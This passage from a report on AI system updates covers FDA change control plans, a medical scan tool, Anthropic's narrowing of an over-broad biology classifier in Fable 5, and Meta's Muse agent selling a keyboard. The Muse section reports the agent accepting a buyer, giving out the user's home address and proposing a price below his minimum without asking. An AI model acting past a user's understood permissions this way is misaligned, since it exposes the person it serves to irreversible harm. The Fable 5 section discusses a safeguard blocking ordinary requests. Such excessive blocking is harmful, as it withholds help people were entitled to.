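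US law deals more directly with planned updates. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that the plan describe:

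- the planned changes;
- how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them;
- what effects they are likely to have.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the second part should cover communication with users, monitoring in real use and the criteria for returning to an earlier version. It should also include a check that the changes have not worsened features the manufacturer did not mean to change.

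For the scan tool, the plan could allow retraining on additional portable scans if sensitivity on portable scans reaches 90% and sensitivity on other scans does not fall. But a new version could meet both conditions and still miss cases the old one caught, so the company should also set a minimum compatibility score.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has not yet provided guidance on thresholds. Participants at its 2025 workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and the report that Rao and colleagues published in March 2026 records this as an unmet need. It also lists open questions, such as what should trigger a new evaluation and when evaluations can stop. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. The report does not include solutions to these problems.

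### Fewer false blocks in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the biology safeguard to block almost all biology requests. It expected many false blocks, but making the safeguard more precise first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a narrower range of biology requests would trigger a fallback. The company had rewritten its rules for which requests are harmful, with advice from inside and outside experts, then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers more of the everyday questions people ask about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, Claude Opus 5, because the same knowledge could help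 someone make a weapon.

The change helps people with ordinary health questions, but the 85% fall in blocks does not show whether the classifier still catches as many of the requests it should block. Suppose it used to block 1,000 requests, 100 of them correctly. After an 85% fall, it would block 150, which could include all 100 of those requests or only 80. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but does not report what share of them the classifier missed before or after the change.

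Users also need to hear about such a change. Someone who stopped asking Fable 5 about her lab results in June will not know that it can now answer unless Anthropic tells her.

### A Muse user who chose "Always"

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's assistant Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*, his screenshots show that Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and twelve minutes later received an automatic message saying "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb was not available.

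Robb had chosen "Always" when he gave Muse permission to use his Marketplace account. Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, citing the Associated Press, reports that he expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or sharing personal details. Mint later reported that Meta said it had not breached its privacy controls, but that it would make the permission prompt clearer.

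Muse also proposed a price $100 below Robb's minimum, which Meta acknowledged was an error. Engineers have to make Muse keep to price limits, but the pickup problem needs a different remedy. Even if Muse had worked perfectly, it could still have arranged the pickup, because Robb and Meta understood "Always" differently.

This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how many others misunderstood the setting, but Meta did not need to know that before it acted. Robb's mistake was easy to make, and nobody can undo sharing an address with a stranger. A single incident can justify a change when the cause is clear and the harm could be serious, but a small rise in an error rate usually calls for more data first.

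Muse's default at launch was to "ask for some actions", with "always ask" as a stricter choice, according to Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*. In November, Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) said that purchases need approval every time. For other tasks, users can choose whether Muse must ask each time and how long a permission lasts. An expiry date is a good idea because it limits the damage if someone misunderstands a permission. But Meta's examples of actions that need approval are sending an email and buying something, so it is unclear whether Muse must also ask before it accepts a buyer's offer.

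A clearer prompt could say, "Muse will accept offers and give buyers your address without asking you." Meta could show it to new users and ask what they think Muse will do. Even if all 20 people in a test answered correctly, up to 14% of users might still misunderstand the prompt, at the 95% confidence level. It would be safer for Muse to ask before it shares an address, whatever the user has chosen.

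### Which changes need a new user test?

A provider cannot run a full user test for every update. It should run one when:

- the wording or meaning of a result, warning or permission changes;
- the system starts to do something without asking;
- the system's errors move to different kinds of cases, even if the screen looks the same;
- people have to review more cases, or cases of a different kind;
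- the provider removes a restriction that people may have come to rely on.

Software tests are enough when the same model moves to a faster server, or when a new version makes no new errors and the screen stays the same. In an emergency, the provider should add a restriction immediately and test it with users afterwards. Removing a restriction is rarely as urgent, so the provider can collect evidence first.

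A notice can also stay the same when the figures behind it change. If the scan tool's miss rate on portable scans fell from 22% to 18%, a notice that it misses "about 1 in 5" would still be accurate, and doctors would still need to read those scans. If the rate fell to 3%, the notice would need a new figure, and its advice might have to change too.

A single cut-off can make a control switch on and off by chance. Suppose the hospital refers portable scans whenever measured sensitivity is below 85%. If true sensitivity were 85%, about half of the measurements would fall below the cut-off, and referral would keep starting and stopping. The hospital could instead stop referral only once measured sensitivity exceeds 92%, and resume it if measured sensitivity falls below 85%.

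### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could compare update schedules at hospitals that use the same tool. They would randomly assign each hospital to one of three schedules for two years:

1. each better version as soon as it passes its tests;
2. one combined update every six months, with practice on the tool's new errors;
3. each better version as soon as it passes its tests, but only if it has a high compatibility score.

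With the doctors' agreement, the researchers would mix in stored scans with known diagnoses. They would count missed cases and false alarms in the weeks after each update as well as over the full two years.

The most useful result would be the number of extra errors people make while they adjust to an update. Suppose doctors miss 5 extra cases while getting used to an update that afterwards prevents 2 misses per 10,000 scans. If the hospital holds the update back and combines it with the next one, doctors adjust only once, but they miss 2 more cases for every 10,000 scans in the meantime. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the next update came within 25,000 scans, assuming that doctors adjust to a combined update as easily as to a single one.

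If doctors needed almost no relearning under the third schedule, hospitals should install compatible updates immediately. If they needed as much as under the first, a high compatibility score would not mean that doctors could still rely on what they had learned, and hospitals should combine updates unless one fixes a serious danger.
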